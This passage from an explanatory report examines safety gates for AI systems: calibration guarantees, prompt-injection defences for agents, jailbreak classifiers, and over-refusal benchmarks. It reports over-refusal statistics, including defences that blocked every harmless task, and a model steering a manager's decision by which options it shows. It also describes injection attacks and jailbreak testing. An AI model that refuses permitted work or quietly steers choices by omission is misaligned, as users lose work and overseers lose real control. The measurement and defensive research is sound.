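Across the three underlying error rates, naive thresholds exceeded the 5% budget in 49% to 73% of trials. The naive rule picks the most permissive threshold that looks good on the calibration cases, and some thresholds look good only by luck. The rule has no guarantee, so these results don't contradict any theorem. The danger is that a company will use the rule and then describe its system as "risk-controlled".

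The Hoeffding rule never went over budget, but it accepted nothing in eight of the nine settings. The clean-run formula helps explain why. Because the search considers up to 200 thresholds, Zhou and Wang divide the permitted 10% chance of a bad result by 200, which leaves 0.05% for each. With the exact limit, a clean run of k cases can then support a 5% budget only if 0.95ᵏ ≤ 0.0005, which requires 149 cases. A single threshold fixed in advance would need only 45. The Hoeffding formula requires 1,520 clean cases, and there were only 200, so the rule would have rejected even a perfect classifier.

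The exact rule was much more useful at looser budgets, but at a 5% budget it too accepted almost nothing, whatever the underlying error rate. A guarantee this strict needs a better classifier or more calibration cases.

Zhou and Wang also tested the rules on new cases from unfamiliar groups. When the calibration and test cases both mixed the same six artificial groups, the exact and betting rules went over budget in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules went over in 9% to 30% of trials. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, overruns depended almost entirely on which image generators were new. With a 20% budget, the exact rule never went over when the new generators included at most one of the three hardest, and always went over when they included all three.

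Setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one brought most of the overruns back within the permitted 10%. But with a 10% budget, it cut the share of cases that the exact rule accepted from 62% to 2%. It also gives no guarantee for groups missing from the calibration cases, so an assistant calibrated on sales files could lack a guarantee when the legal department starts using it.

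### A noisier score certifies less

The quality of the confidence score matters as much as the choice of formula. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used exact limits to decide which answers to accept from an image classifier that was right 92.9% of the time. One score was entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities across possible answers. Another was the distance between the classifier's internal representation of an image and the average representation for the predicted class. A combined score used both, along with the classifier's highest probability.

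| Calibration images | Accepted using entropy | Accepted using the combined score | Accepted using distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | None | None |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% | None |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% | 62.0% |

*Share of 10,000 test images accepted when the error limit had to be 5% or lower.*

Adding distance to entropy made the score worse, because it moved some wrong answers into the most trusted group. The most trusted half of the test images contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combined score. Each extra error in the calibration sample raises the upper limit, especially when the sample is small. With 250 images, no threshold on the combined score could meet the 5% requirement.

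These limits were cautious. With 1,000 calibration images, only about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, partly because the limits had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. The study used one dataset, one training run and a simple measure of distance, so other signals might well help. It also did not test changed conditions, despite the name. The result is still a good reason for a company with only a few hundred labelled files to check that an extra signal improves the ranking before relying on it.

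### Inputs that an adversary chooses

A failure rate is an average weighted by how often each input occurs. Let q(x) be the frequency of input x in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then:

measured failure rate = Σ q(x)h(x)

An adversary can keep reusing one input that fails, even if it would turn up in ordinary use only once in a million requests. Kaur states the general result that a test with no failures on one distribution of inputs does not limit the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two distributions.

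Testing on harmful requests does not automatically provide that link. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use. They may also be a poor sample of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

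Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a larger sample if someone has measured how often they succeed. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because each attempt builds on the last. Suppose a team breaks into 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a vulnerable one. Getting equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures. If the team instead breaks into 85% of acceptable systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one, so its failure is weak evidence. Kaur invented these rates for illustration. Real ones are hard to find because laboratories almost never publish how often their testers break into systems known to be vulnerable.

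### Two defences that both scored zero

Two systems can have the same attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal, for different reasons. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two sets of defences for an AI agent that could send money and email, delete files and post comments.

One set relied on records. Its gate allowed a high-risk action only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and ignored any text claiming that the user had confirmed. Another check restricted details such as the recipient to permitted values. The other set relied mainly on the model's behaviour. Its system prompt told the model to ignore instructions in outside content and never to take high-risk actions without an explicit request. A filter also looked for words such as "transfer" and "delete".

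Yin ran 30 malicious scenarios in 12 variants each, along with 20 harmless tasks, using the model DeepSeek-chat. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as an entry in the payment ledger.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks in which the model proposed a high-risk action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Records | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
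| Model behaviour | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |

With the record-based defences, the model proposed a high-risk action in about half of the attacks, and code blocked the action every time because the model had no way to create a confirmation record. With the behaviour-based defences, the model proposed such actions less often and mostly left the details blank when it did. No harmless task succeeded either. Attackers who adapted over several rounds did not break either set of defences.

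The clean-run formula gives both sets the same limit, which is 0.8% if all 360 attacks were independent or 9.5% if only the 30 scenarios count as separate trials. But the record-based defences also guarantee unconditionally that no high-risk action that the gate covers can run without a recorded confirmation. The behaviour-based defences have only the test results, which could change with a different model or kind of attack.

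Yin then tried both sets on other benchmarks.

| Test | Attacks | No defence | Records | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin's own | 360 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 576 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| JADE | 16 | 87.5% | 0% | 6.2% |

Yin presents the last column as starting at zero and rising as tests get harder. The evidence for this is thin. The 6.2% is one success in 16 attacks, and AgentDojo was arguably easier than Yin's own test, since far fewer attacks succeeded there without any defence. The difference on AgentDojo, 3 successful attacks against 11, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The gap in usefulness was also smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 87.7% of its tasks with the behaviour-based defence and 79.7% with the record-based ones.

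The record-based defences also failed three times on AgentDojo, each time by allowing a password change. The gate checked recipients against a list, and a password change has no recipient. On AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, these defences did no better than having no defence, within the margin of error. A fixed list of recipients works well for banking, where the legitimate payees are mostly known, but less well where tasks often involve someone new.

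Yin, the sole author, wrote the scenarios, the defences and the test system. Most runs used one model, although a small Llama model produced the same two zeros. The perfect score on 20 harmless tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A later audit found 11 successful attacks that AgentDojo's official checks had missed. Such misses can produce a count of zero even when some attacks succeeded.

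## How many legitimate requests does caution refuse?

Caution often refuses more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose employees send 10,000 messages a day through the office assistant, and 1% of them are confidential. A classifier that catches 98% of the confidential messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others gives these daily results:

| | Confidential (100) | Harmless (9,900) |
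|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 98 | 198 |
| Sent | 2 | 9,702 |

Only 98 of the 296 blocks are right, or about a third. The same classifier would look far better in a test with equal numbers of confidential and harmless messages, where 98% of its blocks would be right. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of messages that are confidential to begin with. In odds:

odds that a flagged message is confidential = (1 / 99) × (0.98 / 0.02) = 49 / 99

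The share of blocks that are correct depends on the base rate of confidential messages and on how strongly a flag indicates that a message is confidential. If only one message in 1,000 were confidential, fewer than 5% of the blocks would be correct.

Now suppose the company tightens the threshold, so that the classifier catches 99.5% of confidential messages and wrongly flags 8% of the rest.

| Setting | Leaks a day | False refusals a day | Share of blocks that are right |
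|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 0 | – |
| Normal | 2 | 198 | 33% |
| Strict | 0.5 | 792 | 11% |

The normal setting causes about two false refusals for each leak it prevents. The strict setting prevents 1.5 more leaks a day but adds 594 false refusals, or 396 for each extra leak prevented. Its average over all the leaks it prevents is only eight false refusals per leak, so a company that looks at the average will not notice how many false refusals the change from normal to strict adds for each extra leak prevented.

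### When a refusal is worth its cost

The rule given earlier for abstention, to send a file only if p < r/L, charges for every refusal, justified or not. But refusing a confidential message is the right decision, so only false refusals should count as a cost. Let p be the probability that a message is confidential, C_miss the cost of a leak and C_refuse the cost of a false refusal. Refusing is then cheaper than sending when (1 − p) × C_refuse < p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

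refuse if p > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_miss)

The two rules nearly agree when a leak is much worse than a refusal. If a leak is 100 times worse, the threshold is 1/101 instead of 1/100.

The strict setting blocks 595.5 messages a day that the normal setting would send, and 1.5 of them (0.25%) are confidential. By the rule, blocking them makes sense only if a leak is at least 396 times as bad as a false refusal, so a company that puts the ratio at 100 should keep the normal setting. The rule uses the probability that a message is confidential in actual use. A classifier trained on equal numbers of confidential and harmless files will give scores that are much too high unless engineers correct them for the base rate.

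Leaks and refusals harm different people. If the warehouse memo leaks, the company and the staff at the old warehouse suffer. If the assistant refuses to send a floor plan, an employee loses time and the haulage firm waits for its information. A security team that gets the blame for leaks but does none of the extra work caused by refusals has a reason to set C_refuse too low. It may also overlook that a frustrated employee can send the file from a private account, where no gate checks it.

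A supplier can lose business if its safeguards are too cautious. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude partly because its safeguards intervened so often.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one deployed safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These models screen requests to Claude and its answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a model's safety training.

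Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a prototype classifier system that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by hired testers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Adding an improved version to the model raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. The model blocked 14% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them.

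These figures come from different systems. The testers attacked the prototype, and the version with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, the false-refusal rate was about 1.74%. The sample was also small. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, which is compatible with a true increase of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

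To choose the thresholds, the researchers fixed a budget for false refusals and looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within it. The limits were:

- 0.5 points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations
- 5% refusals on single questions from WildChat
- 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

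A developer who sets a limit on false refusals doesn't have to state how much worse it is to help someone build a weapon than to refuse a legitimate request, but the limit still implies an answer. Suppose that allowing 10,000 more false refusals would stop one more attack. A developer who keeps the limit unchanged is treating that attack as less than 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal.

### Why two stages help

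A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a cheaper system that works in three steps.

1. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations, scores every exchange as Claude writes. It costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.
2. If the score is above a threshold, code passes the exchange to a stronger classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
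3. Code combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the total is too high.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those that reached the stronger classifier.

The first stage can be oversensitive because flagging a message only sends it to a second check. Suppose the office assistant uses the strict setting as its first stage, which flags 99.5 confidential and 792 harmless messages a day. A slower and better classifier then reads those 892 messages, catches 99% of the confidential ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The company then has about 1.5 leaks and 40 false refusals a day, compared with 2 leaks and 198 false refusals at the normal setting. The 5% must be measured on messages that the first stage flagged, because these are harder to classify than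 average. A second classifier that makes the same mistakes as the first would remove few false refusals, and no second stage can catch a confidential message that the first stage misses.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates how much the new design helped users. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. An intermediate two-stage version refused 0.036%, less than the final one. The clearest gain was in efficiency, since the final system needed only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older design did. It also seemed harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate, but a difference that small could be partly luck.

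The 0.05% includes justified refusals, though probably not many. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system refuses every one, 49 of every 50 refusals are still mistaken.

### Higher rates for stronger models

The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, intervened much more often. When they detect a risky topic, the system switches to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

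Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Axios reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next release. The rate that remains after such cuts depends on the starting rate. An 85% cut leaves 1.2% if the starting rate was 8%, and 0.15% if it was 1%.

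In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will still block some benign uses. They trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Claude Opus 5's. This follows the cost rule. A more capable model raises C_miss, which lowers the probability at which refusing makes sense, so the same classifier should refuse more.

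A developer can make a system miss fewer malicious requests by accepting more refusals of harmless ones, or by making the system better at telling them apart. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused malicious requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Only OpenAI's result shows that the newer model distinguishes the requests better, because a lower threshold for refusal could by itself produce Anthropic's result.

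### Benchmarks of excessive refusal

Several public test sets consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten collections. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both labelled it as one. The last column gives the share of harmful requests refused, so higher is better.

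| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, counting blocks by Anthropic's classifier | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
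| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest, the oldest of these sets, no longer distinguishes current models well. The newer sets do, but their designers looked for prompts that provoke refusals, so a score of 30% does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary requests. The scores are more useful for comparing models. For example, Haiku 4.5 refused slightly more of the harmful requests than Gemini 3 Flash, and more than four times as many of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard.

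The measured refusal rate depends heavily on what a tester counts, as the two rows for Opus 5 show. About half of its refusals across the whole collection came from the classifier, before the model had written an answer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 reports very low rates of excessive refusal in several areas of its usage policy. Those rates cover only refusals by the model itself, so they are compatible with the many fallbacks that outside testers saw. Counting refusals by their typical opening phrases can also mislead. A program that did this put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% over the whole collection, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the program found a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%.

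Repeating a refused request seldom helps. Jordan repeated four times each refused prompt that was not from the harmful sets. Haiku 4.5 clearly mixed answers and refusals on 144 of 1,403 prompts, and Opus 5 did so on 30 of 354.

### Some users get most of the refusals

An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for a few people. Suppose a legal department sends 500 of the office assistant's 9,900 harmless messages but receives half of its 198 false refusals. About 20% of that department's harmless messages are then refused, compared with about 1% for everyone else. Rates also vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a chemistry teacher may get refusals that most users never see.

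How often biologists' requests are refused depends heavily on which model they use. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts for *RefusalBench*. Each set asks for the same protein-design work on an ordinary human protein, on a protein from a dangerous germ, and on a toxin or a protein from a tightly restricted germ. Across the 19 models given these prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models had far higher odds of refusing than the others. The same reason code appeared in 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the model.

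Models that refused more often were not necessarily more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with Youden's J, which here is the share of the most dangerous prompts a model refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous prompts. The measure counts every refusal of a dangerous-looking prompt as correct, which is doubtful because a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote.

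The language of a request can also affect refusal. Weidener and colleagues cite Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. But on the biology prompts, a developer's home region did not predict refusal.

Refusals do more damage when a model runs a long automated job, because one refusal can stop all the work that follows. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of a false refusal, the job stops in about a third of cases (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). In practice, a topic that triggers one refusal will probably trigger others, so some researchers will finish every job and others almost none.

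### What strict agent defences cost

Agents can fail to finish legitimate tasks even when no request is refused, so researchers usually measure the share of harmless tasks completed. Ma and Schmid tested three defences on the same AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, including Progent and CaMeL. Progent checks the agent's tool calls against privilege rules. CaMeL is stricter and uses a special interpreter to control both the agent's steps and where its data may go.

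| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |

The agent failed almost 30% of the harmless tasks even with no defence, so the defences should be compared on the 68 tasks it could do. It completed 9 fewer of those with either SecureClaw or Progent, and 39 fewer with CaMeL. Four fewer of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL than against SecureClaw, a difference that could easily be chance, while the difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance.

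Ma and Schmid built SecureClaw and ran CaMeL and Progent through adapters they had written, so the comparison may not show either competitor at its best. A small 2024 model may also perform poorly with CaMeL's unusual way of working. The scoring helped SecureClaw somewhat, because trusted code translated its reference IDs into the exact text that the benchmark expected. In a separate run without that translation, SecureClaw completed 46.4% of the harmless tasks, still well above CaMeL's 29.9%.

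### Drafts, questions and weaker models

A gate that blocks an action can often suggest a safe alternative. When SecureClaw blocks an action, it returns a fixed message with a reason and a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. In Ma and Schmid's tests, these messages raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86% on 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, and from 40% to 67% on 30 tasks from AgentLeak. No additional attacks succeeded. The samples are small, but the method is easy to add and leaves the gate's rules unchanged. SecureClaw's reference IDs also help, because with them hiding a harmless field hinders the agent little.

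The denial message has to make clear what the gate is blocking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a denial. This helps if the user objected only to one particular file, but it is unwelcome if they objected to the whole idea.

Sending a risky request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, still gives the user an answer. This makes sense when the danger comes from the strong model's skill, as with cyberattacks. It would not protect the warehouse memo, which is just as confidential when a weaker model sends it.

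Users also need to know that the switch has happened. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. A hidden restriction is arguably worse than a refusal, because the user has no reason to look for help elsewhere. It would also be missing from any count of refusals.

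The gate can ask the sender a question ("Has this press release been published?") or refer the message to a colleague. Asking the sender is quick, but the sender may be careless or in a hurry. A colleague is more independent, but a referral takes more staff time. In Besanson's tests, the gate referred up to 59% of cases to a person.

### When people stop reading the requests

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do. A request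 to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These counts come from reported accidents, so they do not show how likely a session with automatic approval is to cause harm.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a gate that sends more requests to a human reviewer can be less safe. Suppose a person reviews every message the office assistant's classifier flags. At the normal setting, the reviewer gets 296 messages a day and stops 95% of the 98 confidential ones. The reviewer misses 4.9 and the classifier misses 2, for a total of 6.9 leaks. At the strict setting, the reviewer gets 892 messages, 99.5 of them confidential. If the extra work reduces the share the reviewer stops to below 93.6%, the strict setting leaks more than the normal one. At 85%, it would leak about 15 messages a day. These review rates are invented, but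 a drop of a point or two seems likely when the workload triples and about nine in ten flagged messages are harmless.

The best remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to do this. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage, cut approval prompts by 84%. The sandbox replaces many human judgements with one fixed limit, which works only if someone has configured it correctly. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan at the start, but a plan can't show what the agent will read along the way. Products can also use a model to select which actions are safe enough to run without approval. Claude Code's Auto Mode does this, but any action the model wrongly allows then runs without anyone seeing it.

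According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners and also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting may be a better use of attention than approving each step, provided that the agent's actions can be undone, unlike an email sent to an outside address.

### Simulations with no false refusals

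Researchers who test gates often report how many forbidden actions the gate stopped but say much less about the permitted ones. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a gate for robots in 1,000 randomised simulation trials, and it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. That figure alone doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the gate refused. Yin's behaviour-based defences stopped every attack, but they also stopped every harmless task.

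Even a simulation with no false refusals would be weak evidence that a gate rarely refuses legitimate requests. As with VeriWeave's artificial cases, the program that generates the requests often follows rules much like the gate's own, so it rarely produces anything as ambiguous as a published press release full of financial figures. In Qin and colleagues' trials, all the methods that checked actions in advance performed about equally well, which suggests the simulated cases were fairly clear-cut.

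By the clean-run formula, a gate that allows 1,000 legitimate requests without a mistake could still have a false-refusal rate of 0.3%, or about 30 messages a day for the office assistant. The gate logs every refusal, so the company could get a better estimate by having someone read a random 50 each week. This is easier than looking for leaks, which are hard to find among thousands of sent messages.

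## What can be guaranteed when a model ranks or selects?

If code removes forbidden documents before a model ranks the rest, no ranking error can show a user a forbidden document. This guarantee depends on the permissions being correct. There is no similar guarantee that the document the user needs will appear, and a system can leave it out without breaking any rule.

### From a request to five files

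The office assistant searches thousands of files and passes five to the drafting model. Many retrieval systems choose files with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let q be the list for the request and d the list for a file. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

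Code computes this score for each file, sorts the files by score and passes on the top k, in this case five. Older systems count how often the request's words appear in a file, and give rare words more weight. Both scores measure how closely a file resembles the request, but an essential file may resemble it very little.

### Permissions before ranking

The email to the haulage firm will leave the company, so code can first exclude every file that lacks the label "public". The ranking model then picks its top five from the remaining files. All five will be labelled "public", whether the ranking is excellent, random or under an attacker's control. This does not protect the warehouse memo, which is wrongly labelled "public" and can therefore still be picked.

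*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to a personal assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. The system records who was present when it learned each fact. Later, code admits a fact only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to the audience for that fact. Bob can therefore hear again what he heard in a group, but not what Alice told the assistant privately. If the code cannot identify someone in the conversation, it admits only public facts.

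Liu tested two versions of this design on 10,000 artificial histories. None of the 200,000 contexts they assembled for the model contained a forbidden fact, compared with 82% of contexts when the system ranked everything without a filter. Liu expected this result, having proved that no forbidden fact can reach the model if the system identifies people correctly and every route to the model passes the check. More surprisingly, the filter also improved the search. With it, the search found an average of 97.2% of the evidence that the audience was entitled to see, compared with 67.4% without it, because facts about other people no longer competed for the five places.

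The premise about permissions fails if a model decides them. *ARBITER* (2025) used language models to enforce access rules on artificial roles and documents and reached 85% accuracy.

### Filtering after ranking

Code can also rank all the documents first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. OpenFGA, an open-source system for managing permissions, advises developers to check permissions after retrieval and before the documents reach the language model. This too keeps forbidden text from the model if the check works. In Liu's experiment, no forbidden documents got through when the system ranked first, kept the top 20 and then filtered them.

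*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless rates this as the weakest arrangement, because the search has already returned the forbidden document and only one filter keeps it from the model. The paper recommends filtering during the search, filtering again afterwards, and keeping the most sensitive files in a physically separate store.

Filtering late can also leave too few results. Suppose a new employee may read one file in ten, and code keeps the top 20 before it checks permissions. If permission is unrelated to rank, two files remain on average. The employee gets fewer than five files in about 96% of searches and none at all in 12% (0.9²⁰). OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* warns of this shortage, and Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* says that late filtering can miss matches when the filter is strict or the search retrieves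 few results. Liu's late filter found exactly as much evidence as the early one, but the test included at most eight distracting facts, too few to fill the 20 places. Code can avoid the shortage by searching further down the list until it has five permitted files, though this takes longer.

A user may also learn something from getting too few results. An employee who asks for five files about the old warehouse and gets two can guess that the others exist. The assistant's questions can also reveal restricted information. If an employee asks about "the warehouse announcement" and the assistant replies "Do you mean the closure?", the employee learns of the closure before opening any file. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before the system shows a user any list of possible meanings.

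### Hidden files can still affect the scores

Even a filter that runs before ranking may fail to hide that a file exists. Keyword search commonly gives each word a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of files and n is the number that contain the word. If n includes files the user isn't allowed to read, those files affect the scores of the files the user can read.

*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) showed that a user could exploit this to work out how many files on a shared computer contain a given word. If the word is a secret project's code name, any count above zero is a leak. *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) found the same leak in every open-source search system it examined, and demonstrated it on live services including GitHub. The leak persisted even when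 the query excluded other customers' documents, because the software still counted words across all customers' documents.

Liu's guarantee explicitly excludes this leak, and preventing it would require separate word counts for each audience. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that counts only the files the user may search. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues suggest taking the counts from public text instead. A cosine score from a fixed embedding model avoids this leak because it depends only on the request and the file being scored.

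### The safety notice in sixth place

Suppose the assistant ranks the public files for the haulage firm's quote as follows.

| Rank | File | Score | Reaches the drafting model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor plan | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | List of furniture and machines | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3 | Opening hours | 0.84 | Yes |
| 4 | Quote for an earlier move | 0.79 | Yes |
| 5 | Parking map | 0.77 | Yes |
| 6 | Safety notice: loading bay cannot bear lorries over 7.5 tonnes | 0.76 | No |

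The notice doesn't mention a move, so it scores slightly below the parking map. The assistant sends an accurate email that leaves the notice out, and the firm plans to bring an 18-tonne lorry. This happened even though every label was right, every file was permitted and the gate worked as specified. Setting k to 6 would have included this notice, but another relevant notice might rank ninth.

The risk grows when a task needs several documents. If a system finds each of three needed documents 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three about 85.7% of the time (0.95³). Even if the misses are not independent, the chance of missing at least one is at most 15% by the union bound, so the system finds all three at least 85% of the time.

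| Documents needed | All found, if misses are independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 85% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 50% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 0% |

These minimums hold only if the 95% rate is accurate for the requests the system actually receives. That rate is hard to measure because somebody has to read through the collection to learn which documents each request needed. Unlike a false refusal, an omitted safety notice leaves no entry in the gate's log.

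### Forcing required documents in

Code can bypass the ranking for documents that must be included. For example, the company could require that every email about a site include all safety notices for that site, whatever their scores. The code would add the notices first, then fill the remaining places from the model's ranking.

This guarantees unconditionally that every file labelled "safety notice, old warehouse" reaches the drafting model whenever the request is labelled "old warehouse". The company wants a guarantee that every relevant notice reaches the model, but that again depends on the labels being correct. A person or a program has to recognise the notice as a safety notice, and recognise that a request about "the Mill Road building" concerns the same site. Labels that come from a form or a folder are safer here than labels a classifier infers from the text. For example, the safety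 department could file its notices by site, and the employee could pick the site from a menu.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the rules conflict. If a site has eight notices and the model gets only five files, code should make room or stop, because silently dropping three notices would break the rule. If a required notice is confidential, the gate should refer the request to a person instead of sending an email without it. A drafting model may leave the weight limit out of the email even when the limit is in its input, so it is safer to have code attach the notice.

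### Choosing what a reviewer sees

Omission matters even more when a person makes the final choice from a list that a model has prepared. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for the influence a model has through which options it generates, which it presents and how it describes them. If the rules permit every option on the list, a gate that checks each one will find nothing wrong, yet the model may have steered the outcome by leaving out other permitted options.

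Suppose five haulage firms quote £8,000, £8,500, £9,000, £9,500 and £10,000, and the assistant shows three of the quotes to a manager who always picks the cheapest one shown. If the assistant shows the three most expensive, the £9,000 firm gets the job. By showing a different three, it could give the job to either of the cheaper firms, so the assistant effectively makes the decision that the manager approves.

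The model may have dropped the cheapest firm without any bad intent, for example because its quote arrived as a scanned image. Code can easily fix this case by listing all five quotes, since it can count the quotes that arrive. It has no such list when the options are open-ended, such as ways of organising the move, because the model also generates the options.

### Ordering without removing

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, propose a design for banks in which the model can order the candidates but cannot remove any. Each case ends in one of five decisions: approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. For instance, code declines a case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions warning. For the remaining cases, a separate step produces three candidate decisions and the model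 scores them.

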